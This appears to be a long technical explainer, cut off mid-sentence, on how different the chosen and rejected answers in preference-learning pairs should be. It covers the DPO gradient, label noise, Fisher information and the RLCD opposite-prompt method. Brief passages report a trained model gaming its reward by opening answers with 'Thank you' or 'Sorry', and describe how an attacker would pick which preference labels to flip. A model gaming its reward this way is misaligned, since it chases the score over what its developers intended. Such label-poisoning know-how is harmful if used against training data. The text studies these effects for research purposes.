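# How different the two answers in a preference pair should be: contrast and negative examples in preference learning

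## What a preference pair is, and the claim that wider contrast teaches more

Preference learning trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two answers, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Developers call the better answer the chosen response and the other the rejected response. This training normally follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate answers written or selected for it. SFT only gives the model examples of what to write, while preference pairs also include examples of what to avoid. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the common name "contrastive" for the losses used in preference learning, because each loss comes from comparing two answers, not from either one alone.

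Anyone who builds a set of pairs has to decide how different the two answers should be. Common advice is to make them differ a lot.

In one of Lambert's prompts, a user writes, "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." A blunt answer opens with "You'll be fine" and tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warm answer opens with "That sounds really stressful" and suggests doing one quick run-through, choosing the one or two most important points, and then resting. A developer who wants a warmer assistant would mark the warm answer as chosen. Warmth is then the target attribute, the trait the developer wants the training to change.

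### Who decides which answer is better

People often judge which answer in a pair is better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. In Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), annotators had to choose one of two answers and then rate how strongly they preferred it: significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure".

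A language model can also judge the answers. The developer gives it the prompt, both answers and a written criterion, and uses its choice as the label. This is cheap, but the label can be plainly wrong. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) includes a pair from an existing dataset in which the automatic scorer ranked a wrong answer above a correct one.

Lambert notes that most developers discard the strength of the preference and keep only its direction, no matter who judges the pair. A pair with one excellent and one terrible answer therefore gets the same label in training as a pair in which the annotator barely preferred one answer.

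### Fitting a reward model

The older use of preference pairs is to fit a reward model, a model that gives any answer a single score. This takes an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

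Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, and $r$ is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into one number. They then adjust the weights so that the labels people actually gave become as likely as possible. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, that means minimising

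$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The loss shrinks as the chosen response's score pulls ahead, and it contains no term for how far ahead the score ought to be. The Llama 2 team added one, which asked for a larger score difference on pairs that annotators had called clearly different. Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team took it out again after seeing diminishing returns at larger scale.

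Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty, whose strength is called beta, discourages the language model from drifting too far from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from the start of reinforcement learning.

### Training on the pairs directly

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. The reinforcement-learning stage has a known ideal solution $\pi$, a model that multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that expression for the score gives

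$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the factor cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

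- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same answer. The reference model is usually the model that came out of SFT.
- Each logarithm measures how far training has raised or lowered one answer since the start.
- $\beta$ is the same constant as before. A larger value ties the trained model more closely to the reference model.
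- The whole expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin.

Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, with beta at 0.1. The margin is then 0.1 × (ln 2 + ln 2), or about 0.14, and the loss is 0.63. Before the first step, the loss was 0.69 for every pair, because the model in training and the reference model were identical and every margin was zero. The initial DPO loss therefore contains no information about how much two answers differ in quality. If contrast helps, it must do so through the correctness of the label or through how the two texts change the weights when the gradient raises the probability of one relative to the other.

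### Why two answers from one model are often nearly equal

Rafailov and colleagues describe the standard way to get pairs, which is to sample two answers to the same prompt from the reference model and ask people which is better. Such pairs are on-policy, meaning that the answers come from the model in training. Off-policy pairs come from elsewhere, such as a different model or a public dataset. An on-policy pair becomes slightly off-policy once the model changes. The Llama 2 team collected labels in weekly batches and gathered answers from its latest models before each new round of tuning, so that its reward model would stay accurate on those models' answers.

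Two answers sampled from the same model with the same prompt differ only because sampling is random, so both will probably do whatever the model habitually does. If a trait appears in one answer out of twenty, two independent samples will differ on it just under 10% of the time. Even if the trait appears in half of all answers, they will differ on it only half the time.

The Llama 2 safety data gives a real case. In 18% of the pairs the preferred answer was safe and the other was not. In 47% both answers were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. The team had even drawn the two answers from two different variants of the model, and varied the sampling temperature, to get more diversity. So more than four fifths of a dataset about safety did not cross the line between safe and unsafe at all. (Pairs in which an annotator preferred the unsafe answer to a safe one are missing from these shares, because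 the team left them out.)

When the answers are this close, the label carries little information. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), which builds pairs from two opposed prompts, gives a typical failure of the standard method. A user wants help ruining someone's reputation, and both sampled answers comply. The judge, the small model LLaMA-7B, gave one a 0.422 chance of being the better answer and the other 0.577. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those odds correspond to a score difference of about 0.31. A labeler who chose at those odds would mark the lower-scoring answer as better 42% of the time. Yang and colleagues argue that this label noise, the share of pairs with the wrong answer marked as better, can swamp the signal. The example was at the 60th percentile for decisiveness, so most of the judge's verdicts were even closer. LLaMA-7B was a weak judge, and a current model would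 separate many of these pairs better, but it could not separate answers that are equally bad.

People have the same trouble. The labelers who worked for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In the Llama 2 work, the safety reward model matched the human label on 94.3% of the safety test pairs that annotators had graded "significantly better". The figure fell to 76.3% for "better", 65.7% for "slightly better" and 55.3% for the lowest grade, which is close to chance. The reward model's own weakness may explain some of that fall, but annotators also agreed with one another less often when the two answers were similar. Accuracy over all the safety pairs was 64.5%, which is so low that more than half of the pairs must have been close calls, in the two lowest grades.

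### The claim, and three things "different" can mean

A developer doesn't have to sample both answers from one model. For the vision data described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's team had a language model insert subtle but meaningful errors into good answers, and used the altered versions as rejected responses. Developers who design the answers can choose how much they differ.

The strong form of the claim is that the two answers should be as different as possible. The weaker form is that they should differ clearly on the target attribute and little elsewhere. Yang and colleagues state the weaker form as two rules for writing their prompts, but add that in practice the second, keeping everything else alike, often deserves more of the effort.

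To tell the two forms apart, we need to specify what "different" means. It can mean a quality gap, which is the difference between the two answers' scores from a judge or reward model outside the training loss. If a judge gives the warm answer 5 out of 5 and the blunt one 2, the quality gap is 3. It can also mean a difference on the target attribute. For example, the warm answer acknowledges that the user is under stress, and the blunt one brushes it aside. Finally, it can mean an incidental difference, which is irrelevant to the target attribute. Length is one example, since Lambert's warm answer has 48 words and his blunt answer has 24.

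The quality gap between two answers need not match their difference in warmth. If two answers are equally warm but one advises the user to stay up all night rehearsing, the quality gap is wide, yet a model can't learn anything about warmth from the pair. A judge that favors brevity might also score the blunt and warm answers about the same, although they differ sharply in warmth.

"Margin" has more than one meaning in this field. Lambert uses it for a difference between ratings. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* calls the quality gap the "explicit reward margin" and the quantity inside the DPO loss the "implicit reward margin". Selecting pairs with a large explicit margin and selecting pairs with a small implicit margin are both established practices, and the same paper shows that one can select a pair the other rejects. It is safer to use "margin" only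 for the quantity in the loss.

The main argument for wide contrast is that pairs are mislabeled less often when the two answers are further apart. Yang and colleagues concede that wide contrast also removes the examples close to the boundary between categories, which are usually the ones a classifier learns most from. They reply that close examples help only if somebody can label them correctly, and an automatic judge often cannot. That seems right for harmlessness as judged by a 7B model, but it has much less force for arithmetic, where a program can check the answer and a close pair adds no label noise.

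Incidental differences between the answers weaken the strong form of the claim. The label on the warm and blunt pair doesn't show whether one answer was preferred for its sympathy, its length or its more specific advice. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a credit assignment problem. Making two answers differ in every respect gives cleaner labels but makes this problem worse.

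Researchers also disagree about what makes a preference pair useful for training. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a relative difference in quality can be enough to improve a model even when both answers are weak. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen response matters most, and that contrast helps mainly because the usual ways of widening it also raise that quality. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues emphasize avoiding incidental differences between the answers. They want pairs to be "minimally contrastive", so they have a stronger model lightly revise an answer.

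These positions lead to different predictions when a developer changes one ingredient at a time. Replacing the rejected response with a worse one, while keeping the chosen response the same, should teach the model more if learning depends on the contrast, but should change little if it depends on the chosen response. If the developer instead cuts the warm answer to 24 words without lowering its warmth or score, any improvement would have to come from removing an incidental difference.

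## How to work out the gradient a pair gives

A gradient lists, for each parameter of a model, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, so the gradient of the DPO loss on one pair shows everything the model can learn from that pair at that point in training.

Deriving it takes one use of the chain rule. Call the margin $m$, so that the loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$.

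- When the margin changes, the loss changes at the rate $-(1-\sigma(m))$, which equals $-\sigma(-m)$.
- When the parameters change, the margin changes at the rate $\beta\,[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)]$. The reference model is frozen, so its terms are constants and drop out.

The expression in square brackets is the difference vector, $\delta$. Multiplying the two rates gives

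$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\;\sigma(-m)\;\delta$$

Training subtracts this gradient, so it moves the parameters along $+\delta$, the direction that most quickly raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Beta is the same for every pair. The logistic term is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the pair only through the current margin. The two texts directly affect the gradient only through the difference vector $\delta$.

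Rafailov and colleagues give this formula in the body of their paper. (Their appendix derives it again with the two responses swapped and ends up with $\sigma(m)$ as the weight, which would make training push hardest on the pairs it has already learned. The version in the body is the correct one.)

### What the first step depends on

Before training, every margin is zero, so every pair has a weight of one half and pushes the parameters along $\beta\delta/2$. Neither this expression nor the initial loss includes the quality gap. If a judge scored the answers in one pair 9 and 2 out of 10, and those in another pair 6 and 5, swapping the scores between the two pairs would leave both gradients unchanged.

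Some losses do contain the gap. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) studies Direct Nash Optimization, which replaces the label with a target $t$ between 0 and 1, the logistic function of the difference between the two answers' expected win rates. Differentiating its loss gives a weight of $t-\sigma(m)$. At the first step, a pair with a target of 0.6 gets a weight of 0.1, a fifth of what DPO would give it, and the weight falls to zero once $\sigma(m)$ reaches 0.6. The practical version of the algorithm keeps only pairs whose judge scores are far apart and treats their targets as 1, so its loss becomes the plain DPO loss and no longer contains the gap. Treating the targets as 1 is a loose approximation that also requires rescaling the win rates, because two win rates can differ by at most 1 and $\sigma(1)$ is only 0.73.

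### Where the two texts cancel

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The log-probability of the answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The difference vector is therefore the sum of the token gradients for one answer minus the sum for the other. If the two answers begin with the same tokens, those tokens have the same context and the same gradient, so their terms cancel. If the answers are identical throughout, the difference vector is zero and the pair gives no gradient.

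After the answers diverge, the gradients of even identical tokens may not cancel, because the tokens now follow different text. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) analyze pairs of records written in JSON, a structured format, where the chosen and rejected responses may differ by a single label. Everything before that label drops out of the gradient. The brackets and field names after it leave small remainders, and a long record can leave many. Much of the update therefore goes to formatting instead of the label that makes one record right and the other wrong, which Fodeh and colleagues call "gradient dilution". DPO does not correct for this. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that DPO multiplies every token's gradient by the same beta, however different those gradients are.

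The position of a difference matters as well as its size. Lambert's warm and blunt answers differ from the first word, so none of their gradient terms cancel. If a developer moved the sympathetic sentence to the end of an otherwise identical answer, almost all of the gradient would come from that sentence.

The probability of the shared text can still change even though its terms cancel in the gradient, because the same parameters produce all of the text. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that a long shared opening makes both answers' log-probabilities more likely to rise or fall together, and when both fall, the result is likelihood displacement.

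The length of the difference vector also has a rough ceiling. If $g_c$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, then

$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2 = \lVert g_c\rVert^2 + \lVert g_r\rVert^2 - 2\,\langle g_c, g_r\rangle$$

The last term is large for similar texts, which makes the difference vector short, and near zero for unrelated texts. Once the texts are unrelated, making them even less related doesn't lengthen the vector. It gets longer only if one of the two gradients does, for example because an answer has more tokens or less likely ones.

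### How a pair stops contributing

The weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and falls as the margin grows, to 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.12 at 2 and less than 0.01 at 5. A pair that the model currently gets wrong has a negative margin and a weight above 0.5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the weight as an adaptive learning rate.

With beta at 0.1, a margin of 2 means that the log-probability of the chosen response has risen by 20 relative to that of the rejected one. This multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by almost 500 million. If both responses have 200 tokens, that requires each token's probability to rise by about 5% in the chosen response and fall by about 5% in the rejected one.

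Rafailov and colleagues also tried training without the weight, raising the log-probability of chosen responses and lowering that of rejected ones. On a summarization task, the model degenerated into repeating the word "when". The weight prevents this by shrinking a pair's gradient once the model has separated the two responses, whether by the target attribute or by something else.

### Why a longer difference vector isn't always better

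Suppose only two directions in parameter space matter. Moving along one changes the target attribute, and moving along the other changes something incidental, such as house style. The invented numbers below show how a high-contrast pair can still teach the model the wrong thing.

| Source of the two answers | Difference vector (target, incidental) | Length | Cosine with the target axis |
|---|---|---|---|
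| Two samples from one model | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| One model given opposite prompts | (1.5, 0.9) | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Two unrelated models | (1.5, 4.0) | 4.27 | 0.35 |

The cosine is the progress on the target attribute from a step of length 1. The unrelated models produce by far the longest vector, but most of it points along the incidental axis. For a step of the same length, the opposite prompts give about two and a half times as much progress as the unrelated models.

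The longer vector also makes the pair's weight fall sooner. A small step along $\delta$ raises the pair's own margin in proportion to $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, which is 18.3 for the unrelated models and 3.1 for the opposite prompts, so the unrelated pair's margin grows about six times as fast at first. House style accounts for 88% of that growth (16.0 out of 18.3). The model can therefore reduce the loss on such a pair largely by learning to sound like the model that wrote the chosen responses, and once it has done so, the weight is too small for the pair to change much else.

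Training averages over many pairs, which shrinks incidental differences that point in random directions. Rafailov and colleagues used batches of 64. If an incidental difference of 0.9 is as likely to favor the chosen response as the rejected one, its average over 64 pairs is typically around 0.9/8, or 0.11. The batch from a single model then has an average near (0.2, 0.11), and its cosine with the target axis rises from 0.22 to 0.87. But if a developer always takes the chosen response from one model and the rejected response from another, the style difference has the same sign in every pair, and averaging doesn't remove it. Developers should therefore worry much more about incidental differences that correlate with the label than about ones that vary randomly.

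### What clipping and Adam do to length

Ordinary training setups remove much of the advantage of a long gradient, because most developers clip gradients. If the length of a batch's gradient exceeds a threshold, often 1, the software scales the whole gradient down to the threshold without changing its direction.

For each parameter, the Adam optimizer divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If every gradient were five times as long, the numerator and denominator would both grow fivefold and the step would stay the same. RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used, also divides by a running root mean square. At the first step even beta cancels, although it still affects how quickly the pairs' weights fall later.

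Length does still matter inside a batch, because the software averages the pairs before it clips or rescales anything. In a batch made up half of opposite-prompt pairs and half of pairs from unrelated models, the average is (1.5, 2.45) and the cosine is 0.52. That is much closer to the 0.35 of the unrelated models alone than to the 0.86 of the opposite prompts. So adding a batch of very wide pairs to a carefully built set can undo some of the care. (Adam also rescales each parameter separately, which bends the direction of the step somewhat, so these cosines are only a guide.)

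### Choosing pairs by direction

If direction matters more than length, a developer might select pairs by the direction of their gradients. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive a rule for this, GAP-DPO, in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*. Their model writes text, such as a product review, as a particular user would. Each candidate answer has an outside score $q$, and they ask how much a small DPO step on a given pair would raise the model's average score. To first order, the increase is the inner product of the step and the gradient of the average score, so a pair helps when the two point in similar directions.

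They estimate the score gradient from the same two answers. If the gradients of the two answers have equal squared length $C$ and a cosine of $\rho$ with each other, the estimated gain at the first step works out to

$$\frac{\beta C}{2}\,(1-\rho)\,(q_c - q_r)$$

This is the quality gap times $1-\rho$, which measures how different the two answers are with respect to the model's parameters. $1-\rho$ is close to zero for two nearly identical answers, even if the judge scores them far apart.

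Computing gradients for every candidate would take too much computation, so Jin and colleagues assume that $\rho$ is zero and that $C$ is the same for every pair. This leaves the quality gap times $\sigma(-\hat z)$, where $\hat z$ is the pair's margin under an earlier or auxiliary model. GAP-DPO therefore picks pairs that have a wide quality gap and that that model doesn't already rank correctly with confidence. Despite its name, it never computes a gradient direction when it selects pairs. The assumption about $\rho$ is doubtful for answers with a long shared opening, since *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* traces the problem it describes to exactly the inner products that GAP-DPO sets to zero.

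In the experiments, a LLaMA2-7B model wrote ten candidates for each prompt. The score was ROUGE, which measures overlap in wording with what the user actually wrote. The table gives ROUGE-1 on held-out prompts.

| Training | Abstracts | Product reviews | Headlines | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.367 | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
| DPO, user's own text over a random sample | 0.249 | 0.327 | 0.164 | 0.332 |
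| DPO, pairs chosen by likelihood ratio | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.196 | 0.339 |
| DPO, widest quality gap | 0.448 | 0.496 | 0.251 | 0.383 |
| DPO, quality gap times $\sigma(-\hat z)$ | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.264 | 0.386 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from selecting on the quality gap. The factor $\sigma(-\hat z)$ adds 0.013 on headlines and less than 0.003 elsewhere. Selecting pairs by ROUGE and then evaluating by ROUGE also favors the method. One row pairs the user's own text with a random sample from the model. Those pairs have excellent chosen responses and plenty of contrast, yet on three of the four tasks the model ended up worse than it was after SFT. We would expect this from the two-axis example, because human and model text differ in many incidental ways, and here always in the same direction. Jin and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

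*GAW-PO* (2026) compares gradients to reweight tokens, not to choose pairs. It measures how similar the gradient of each token in the rejected response is to the gradient of the chosen response, and to an aggregate gradient over the chosen responses in the whole dataset. A token whose gradient is highly similar to either gets a weaker penalty, because suppressing it would also suppress something the developer wants.

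### What wrong labels cost

Everything so far assumes that the labels are right. A wrong label swaps the two answers, which turns the difference vector around. Suppose a random share $e$ of the labels are wrong. At the first step, a share $1-e$ of the pairs push along $\delta$ and a share $e$ push against it, so the average push is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\big[(1-e)-e\big]\,\delta = \frac{\beta}{2}\,(1-2e)\,\delta$$

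If a fraction $e$ of the pairs have flipped labels, the signal is multiplied by $1-2e$. The random variation from pair to pair hardly shrinks, because flipping a vector doesn't change its length. Averaging $n$ pairs divides the random variation by $\sqrt n$, so keeping the same ratio of signal to variation takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs.

| Share of wrong labels | Signal left | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
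|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 2.8 |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 11 |
| 0.42 | 0.16 | 39 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 100 |

Cutting the error rate from 0.35 to 0.10 therefore saves a factor of about seven (0.64/0.09), which is the strongest quantitative argument for wide contrast. The 0.42 row is for the pair about ruining someone's reputation that LLaMA-7B scored almost as a tie.

In the two-axis example, an error rate of 0.35 would cut the average target component of the same-model pairs from 0.2 to 0.06, about half the incidental component of 0.11 that remains after averaging 64 pairs.

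A developer can use agreement between labelers to estimate how many more pairs are needed because of labeling errors. If each labeler errs independently at the rate $e$, two of them agree with probability $A = (1-e)^2 + e^2$, so $(1-2e)^2 = 2A-1$. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 16% and 2.2 times as many pairs as perfect labels would need. Labelers who share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, will agree more often than independent errors would allow, so this method will underestimate their error rate.

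The factor of seven assumes that the difference vector varies a lot between pairs, as it does in real data. If every pair had the same difference vector, wrong labels would be the only source of variation and the factor would be about eighteen.

The factor $1-2e$ also describes only the start of training. As the model learns from the correct pairs, the margins of the mislabeled ones turn negative and their weights rise. When correctly labeled pairs of some kind reach a margin of 2, each has a weight of 0.12, while a mislabeled pair of the same kind has a weight of 0.88. The margin stops growing when the gradients from the two groups cancel, at $\log\frac{1-e}{e}$. That is 2.2 for an error rate of 0.10 and only 0.62 for 0.35. *ROPO* (2024) proves a more general version in which even a perfect labeler is sometimes undecided. Random flips shrink the distance between DPO's final preference probability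 and one half by the same factor of $1-2e$. A true preference of 90% becomes 82% at an error rate of 0.10 and 62% at 0.35, and adding more pairs with the same error rate doesn't correct this.

A loss can correct for label errors if the developer knows the error rate, $e$. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes this rate is known, but in practice tunes it by cross-validation. Its loss combines the observed and reversed labels and divides by $1-2e$. This restores the average signal but also magnifies the random variation, so the developer still needs extra pairs.

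Wrong labels do more damage on wide pairs. A correctly labeled pair has the gradient $-\beta\sigma(-m)\delta$, and flipping the label makes it $+\beta\sigma(m)\delta$. Because $\sigma(-m)+\sigma(m)=1$, the flip changes the gradient by exactly $\beta\delta$, whatever the margin. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) builds its defenses on this property, in a simplified model where $\delta$ stays fixed during training. An attacker who can flip only a few labels would do best to pick pairs with long difference vectors. Automatic pipelines can also flip labels by accident, for example when a model refuses to write a bad answer as prompted and writes a good one instead.

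Results from controlled tests broadly match the algebra. *CompassDPO* (2026) trained on a safety dataset with 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels flipped at random, and evaluated on clean data. Every method got worse as the share of flipped labels rose, and plain DPO was highly sensitive to it.

Real errors, however, are concentrated in close pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate error probability for each pair. A pair has no effect on training when this estimate is one half, and can reverse the direction of training when it is higher. Under uniform noise, discarding pairs at random would leave the error rate unchanged, but when errors are concentrated in close pairs, dropping those pairs lowers it.

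A pair with a correct label can also push the model the wrong way if its difference vector points away from what the task requires. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a factor of the same form, $1-2c$. For a given source of rejected responses, $c$ is the share of its push that works against the task.

### How much one comparison reveals about a score

In the noise calculation, wider pairs are always better because the error rate keeps falling as the answers move apart. But a pair with an obvious winner is little help in fitting a reward model, where the aim is to estimate how much each feature of an answer adds to its score. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares such a pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, from which you learn little about how good either player is.

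Fisher information measures this. It says how precisely an observation pins down an unknown parameter, and the variance of a good estimate is roughly one divided by the total information. Take the simplest case, a score that depends on a single feature with an unknown coefficient $w$, whose true value is 1. If the two answers differ by $d$ on the feature, their scores also differ by $d$, and under the Bradley–Terry model the better answer wins with probability $p=\sigma(wd)$. Let $z$ be 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The log-likelihood of the label is

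$$\ell(w) = z\log p + (1-z)\log(1-p), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dw} = (z-p)\,d$$

The Fisher information is the variance of that derivative. Since $z$ has variance $p(1-p)$,

$$I(d) = d^2\,p(1-p)$$

The factor $d^2$ gives more weight to a wide difference, because a change in the coefficient then has a larger effect on the outcome. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when both outcomes are equally likely and zero when one is certain.

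| Score difference $d$ | Better answer wins | Fisher information | Comparisons needed, relative to the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 1.05 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.41 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.17 | 2.6 |

The information peaks near $d=2.4$, where the better answer wins about 92% of the time. So moderately different pairs are better for estimating a score than nearly equal or maximally different ones. Any difference between about 1.5 and 3.5 gives at least three quarters of the maximum information. Over the range in the table, too small a difference loses more information than too large a one. The 16% error rate estimated for Ouyang and colleagues' labelers would correspond to a difference of about 1.6 if all their pairs were alike, which is within the 1.5 to 3.5 range. In reality, this average combines easy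 pairs and near ties.

This result is about measuring how strongly a feature matters. Finding out whether it matters at all, and in which direction, is an easier problem, and wider pairs give more evidence for it. The average evidence that one comparison gives against a coefficient of zero (the expected log-likelihood ratio) is 0.03 at $d=0.5$, 0.41 at 2.4 and 0.65 at 5, and it keeps rising toward a ceiling of $\log 2$, or 0.69. A developer who only wants to push a model toward warmth is closer to this second problem and loses little by using very wide pairs, as long as they differ in warmth and not much else. Moderate pairs are necessary if the developer needs a reward model to rank two fairly good answers.

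The calculation also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model correctly predicts how often people make mistakes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, says to read the model as a local approximation to a more complex process. Real labelers sometimes misread an answer or click the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. If 10% of labels flip at random regardless of the difference, the peak falls from 0.44 to 0.18 and shifts down to about $d=1.8$. The information at $d=5$ drops from 0.17 to less than 0.01, so easy pairs become almost useless for estimating the coefficient. The formula also doesn't apply when the label comes from how the developer made the pair, because that label isn't sampled from the Bradley–Terry model.

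### Using this to choose comparisons

With many features, the Fisher information becomes a matrix, and a good set of comparisons has to cover all of the features. In active reward modeling, Shen and colleagues choose comparisons by D-optimality, a standard criterion from experimental design. It picks the batch whose total information matrix has the largest determinant. A hundred copies of the same comparison would have a determinant of zero, because they leave every other feature unmeasured. Shen and colleagues use the inputs to the last layer of the current reward model as the features, and they estimate $p$ from the same model. After each batch of labels, they retrain the model and choose the next batch.

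The experiments compared D-optimal selection with several other strategies on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, using answers from three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each round drew 500 prompts with ten answers each and selected 125 to 1,000 pairs, which an existing reward model labelled in place of human annotators. Two of the other strategies correspond to the extremes in the table above. One picks the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain under the current model, and the other picks those with the largest predicted score difference. D-optimal selection led to more accurate rankings of test answers than either, and its results varied less over five repetitions.

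That alone doesn't show that moderate differences are best, since D-optimal selection also spreads its choices over more features. But it beat another rival too, one that maximizes the same determinant without the factor $p(1-p)$. This comparison is a better test of the moderate-difference argument because the rival seeks variety but ignores how predictable each outcome is. The remaining weakness is that the labels came from a model, not from people. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that D-optimal selection also depends on having useful features.

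*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that a real judge's errors can balance out over an ordinary sample of comparisons but stop balancing out when an algorithm selects the comparisons. For example, a judge might favor long answers on some topics and short ones on others. If the algorithm selects more pairs on the first group of topics because they are more informative, the reward model will learn that longer is better. A developer who checks a judge on random pairs and then uses it to label selected ones should check it again on the selected pairs.

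## Making pairs with opposite prompts

A developer who wants two answers to differ on some trait can ask a model for the difference. Yang and colleagues built a method on this idea, RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation), which needs neither human labelers nor a judge. It has five steps:

1. Write a positive version of each prompt, which asks for the target attribute, and a negative version, which asks for its opposite.
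2. Sample one answer to each version from the same model.
3. Mark the answer to the positive version as chosen, without checking either answer.
4. Fit a reward model to the pairs.
5. Use reinforcement learning to train the language model on the reward model's scores.

The last two steps are standard, so the method's success depends on the first three. The main alternative is RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), in which a model answers the same prompt twice and a judge, often the same model, picks the better answer. Context distillation is simpler. The developer fine-tunes the model to imitate the answers to the positive prompt only, with no rejected responses.

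### Writing the two prompts

Yang and colleagues wanted the two prompts to differ as much as possible on the target attribute and as little as possible in wording. Their harmlessness and helpfulness prompts were conversations that ended with "Assistant:", and they inserted a short description before the colon, such as "(giving a helpful response)" or "(giving an unhelpful response)". For harmlessness, they wrote sixteen pairs of descriptions and drew one pair at random each time. One pair was "(thoughtful response)" and "(thoughtless response)". With another, they asked the model to simulate "a very kind person" or "a really evil person". They also gave the assistant's earlier turns the opposite description, which increased the contrast.

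Similar wording in the two prompts matters because any incidental difference they cause between the answers, such as in formality, will probably go in the same direction in every pair and so won't average out.

Yang and colleagues put more effort into the wording than into strengthening the contrast because they found that training amplified even small hints. For example, the RLCD descriptions at first mentioned politeness often, as the instructions for the RLAIF judge did. The trained model soon began most of its answers with "Thank you" or "Sorry", an easy way to raise its reward, so they removed many of the mentions.

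In the main example, a user wants to ruin someone's reputation with a damaging accusation. LLaMA-7B scored two equally bad answers 0.42 and 0.58. When given opposite prompts, the same model began one answer with "That's a bad idea for multiple reasons" and the other with "By all means, please do".

### Giving up close pairs for cleaner labels

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues use a simplified model to weigh the loss of close pairs against the gain in label accuracy. Each answer's true value on the attribute is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that depends on the prompt. The judge's estimate of each value has a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1.

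In RLAIF, both answers come from the same distribution, and the judge labels 75% of the pairs correctly. On close pairs, where the true values differ by at most 0.2, it labels only 52.8% correctly.

RLCD's labels don't depend on the judge. If the positive prompt's mean is higher by $\Delta$, its answer really is better with probability

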